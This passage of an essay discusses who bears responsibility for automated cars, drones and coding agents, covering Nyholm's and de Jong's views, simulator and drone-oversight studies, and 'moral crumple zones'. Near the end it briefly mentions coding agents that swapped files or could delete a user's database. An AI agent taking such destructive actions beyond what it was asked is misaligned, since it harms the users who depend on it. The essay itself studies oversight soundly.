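Nyholm thinks an automated car is a modest kind of agent. It pursues goals and follows rules within a limited domain, while somebody supervises it and can stop it. Unlike a responsible agent, it can't understand criticism or defend what it did. He therefore regards the car as a subordinate partner in a collaboration with the people who set its goals and manage it. On this view, we should ask which of those people are most responsible.

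He suggests five questions for finding them, which de Jong lists. The table applies the questions to the British commuter from the Automated Vehicles Act example while her car is driving itself. The answers are inferences from her situation.

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Who supervises or controls the car? | The company behind it |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The commuter |
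| Whose preferences does its driving style follow? | Mainly the company's |
| Who is best placed to watch it on the road? | The commuter, though she has no duty to |
| Who understands how it works? | The company |

De Jong's main objection is that the five answers can point to different people who may not be collaborating with each other, as the split between the commuter and the company illustrates. In one of Nyholm's own examples, a driver wants to go to the grocery store and a company's software picks the route. Each has a partnership with the car, but they have no common plan. If the car crashes, it isn't clear how to divide the responsibility between them. The problem gets worse if several unconnected firms wrote parts of the software.

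De Jong is right that a list of the people involved doesn't show how much blame each deserves. But difficulty in dividing responsibility doesn't mean that nobody is responsible. If one of two engineers ignored a warning, that engineer is at fault even if an investigator can't find out which one it was.

De Jong also worries that if many people each bear a small share of the blame, the shares may not add up to what the harm deserves. This assumes that blame is a fixed amount to be divided, which seems doubtful. If two people each knowingly disable one of a truck's two braking systems, both can be fully to blame for the resulting collision.

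The law can assign responsibility in advance, as it does in Britain. Danaher cautions, and de Jong agrees, that it is easier to settle who pays this way than who deserves punishment. The head of a company may have had no realistic way to anticipate a particular crash, so people could reasonably think it unfair to put all the blame on that person.

### A simulator study of drivers' control

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 people in a driving simulator to find out whether drivers experience meaningful control. Each drove a 1.4 km stretch of two-lane road nine times, once with manual steering and eight times with automated steering. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers controlled only the wheel. They had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane.

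In every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would hit them unless the driver intervened. The drivers knew that the automation might fail and that they had to correct it, but they did not know when this would happen.

Half of the automated runs used shared steering, in which the driver and the software could turn the wheel at the same time. In the other half, they took turns steering, with the software giving up control when the driver pushed hard enough and beginning to take it back once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. After each run, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

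With shared steering, drivers intervened more often, reacted sooner to the failure, had more time left before a collision and used less peak force. They also seemed to feel more in control, though George and colleagues hadn't predicted this and treat it as something to follow up in later studies. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and didn't differ significantly.

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings but confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the software pushed the wheel in opposite directions. They also found that drivers who reacted more slowly reported more control, a statistically significant link but the opposite of what they had predicted.

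Building a theory on that second result would be risky. With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. A simple correction lowers the threshold to about 0.3%. The result about feeling understood passes (p = 0.001), but the one about reaction times doesn't (p = 0.014).

Even the confirmed link isn't evidence of tracking, because the software followed a pre-recorded path and couldn't understand anybody. Drivers who felt understood were probably noticing that the wheel didn't resist them. George and colleagues accept that people may feel in control without being able to affect the outcome. They studied only drivers, most of them from a university and all aged 23 to 36, so the experiment can't show whether anyone at a car company would meet the tracing condition. It does suggest that shared steering kept these drivers more ready to act.

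### Overseers with one option left

A company can make oversight safer by stopping the overseer from choosing badly. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. 274 people watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. They had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all.

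A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left participants with six, four, two or one available, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they and others were.

Only the group with a single option felt less responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. The single-option group was also the only one that made better decisions, as cutting the options from six to two didn't significantly improve accuracy. The single-option design therefore made the drone safer but left the human almost nothing to contribute.

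Part of the difference in felt responsibility may also come from what happened in earlier rounds. People with one option had seen the drone survive almost every time, while many of the others had probably already crashed it through their own choices and may have had those mistakes in mind when they answered. The experiment also doesn't show whether participants who felt less responsible held anyone else more responsible. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't increase, and the paper is inconsistent about whether their ratings of the AI changed.

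Nobody in any group could have prevented the last crash, yet people who had chosen between two useless actions still felt responsible. The feeling therefore seems to depend on having a choice, whether or not the choice could have helped. Faas and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices". The button that rejected every action was arguably already a pseudo-choice, since it gave even the single-option group a formal veto but couldn't save the drone. People used it in less than 2% of decisions.

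### Whether meaningful control is measurable

Lawyers still find the concept vague and disputed, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The scores in the evaluation cascade are also personal judgments, so two evaluators might disagree about whether a driver's understanding deserves a 2 or a 3.

Tracking is easier to test than the philosophy suggests, because evaluators can change the circumstances and observe how the system responds. For example, they can send a dummy without a yellow vest in front of the truck. At Uber, a test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk could have exposed the software's most important blind spot before the Tempe crash.

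Interviews can test part of the tracing condition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a study that applied both conditions of meaningful human control to interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. The paper proposes similar interviews about coding agents, asking, for example, when people think an action needs human approval. If a developer and a manager give different answers, they don't agree on who is responsible for what, and it is much better to discover this before a database is lost.

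No test can determine whose reasons should count, though. A robotaxi that waits at a dark junction is responding to its company's reasons for caution, but the ambulance crew behind it has a better reason for it to move. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about this, and that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. A high score therefore wouldn't mean that the system was good.

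### A responsible person with little power

More worryingly, the tracing condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first stated it, requires a person with understanding and moral awareness, but a person can have both without being able to change anything. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that this person needn't be the one whose reasons the system tracks.

Suppose a depot's trucks respond well to the managers' wish to deliver medical supplies quickly. The monitor knows exactly how the trucks could hurt someone and has signed a form accepting responsibility. She has asked for a lower speed limit, but the managers have refused. Both conditions are formally met, since the system tracks the managers' respectable reasons and its conduct can be traced to a monitor who understands it. Yet the monitor is a moral crumple zone, because she would be blamed for harm she had little power to prevent.

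A later version of the theory fixes most of this. George and colleagues base their questions on four properties proposed by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, one of which requires people to have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. This protects the monitor only if the person with the authority is also the one who will be held responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that when someone's responsibility exceeds their control, an organisation can move the responsibility to whoever already has control. In this case, the responsibility would move to the managers.

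### When the operator's part is nominal

Douer and Meyer found that a sensible operator adds almost nothing to a much better machine, so a company could give that operator full authority and thorough training and still be keeping them mainly for show. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, likewise argues that a nominal supervisor doesn't close a responsibility gap.

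This is a strong objection to any rule that only requires an operator to be present. It is a weaker objection to tracking and tracing, which allow someone other than the operator to have control. At the Israeli dairy, the operator's measured share was zero, but whoever chose the sensors, the flushing procedure and what the control-room display showed had largely determined when milk would be lost.

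The entropy formula can't measure this kind of influence. If a manager sets a procedure once and never changes it, the manager's choices don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero. A low score for the operator is a good reason to look for control further up, but it doesn't show whether anyone there has it.

At the dairy, perhaps nobody met the tracing condition. The two managers who thought the operator should have consulted the supervisor seem not to have realised that the plant couldn't work that way. If so, the condition failed among the managers, where few people would have looked for the problem.

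### How much one person has to understand

Longo objects that theories based on control, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, are modelled on an ideal person who always knows what is happening and can always step in. Longo draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie to suggest a lower standard. Under this standard, people should generally be able to recognise and respond to the reasons that matter in their role, and should get fair criticism and feedback over time.

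On this approach, an investigator would separate overload, culpable rule-breaking and reasonable disagreement about the rules. The Lion Air captain seems to have been overloaded, Vasquez seems to have been culpable for breaking the rules, and the dairy's argument about whether to consult the supervisor seems to have been a reasonable disagreement about them. These distinctions would have improved several of the public arguments about who was to blame.

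The objection is only partly fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, since they designed their theory for systems in which no operator steps in. But tracing still requires somebody to understand a system that thousands of people may have helped to build. For a coding agent based on a large language model, even the developers can't predict each command, which brings back step 3 of the original argument.

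Nyholm's example of the random device suggests that a person can be responsible for a system without predicting its every action, as long as they know what it could damage, roughly how likely that is, and what would limit the harm. Grigorev couldn't have predicted that his agent would swap two files, but he could have known that it could delete his database. If nobody at a company knows even this much about a product, whoever decided to release it can still be held responsible for that decision.
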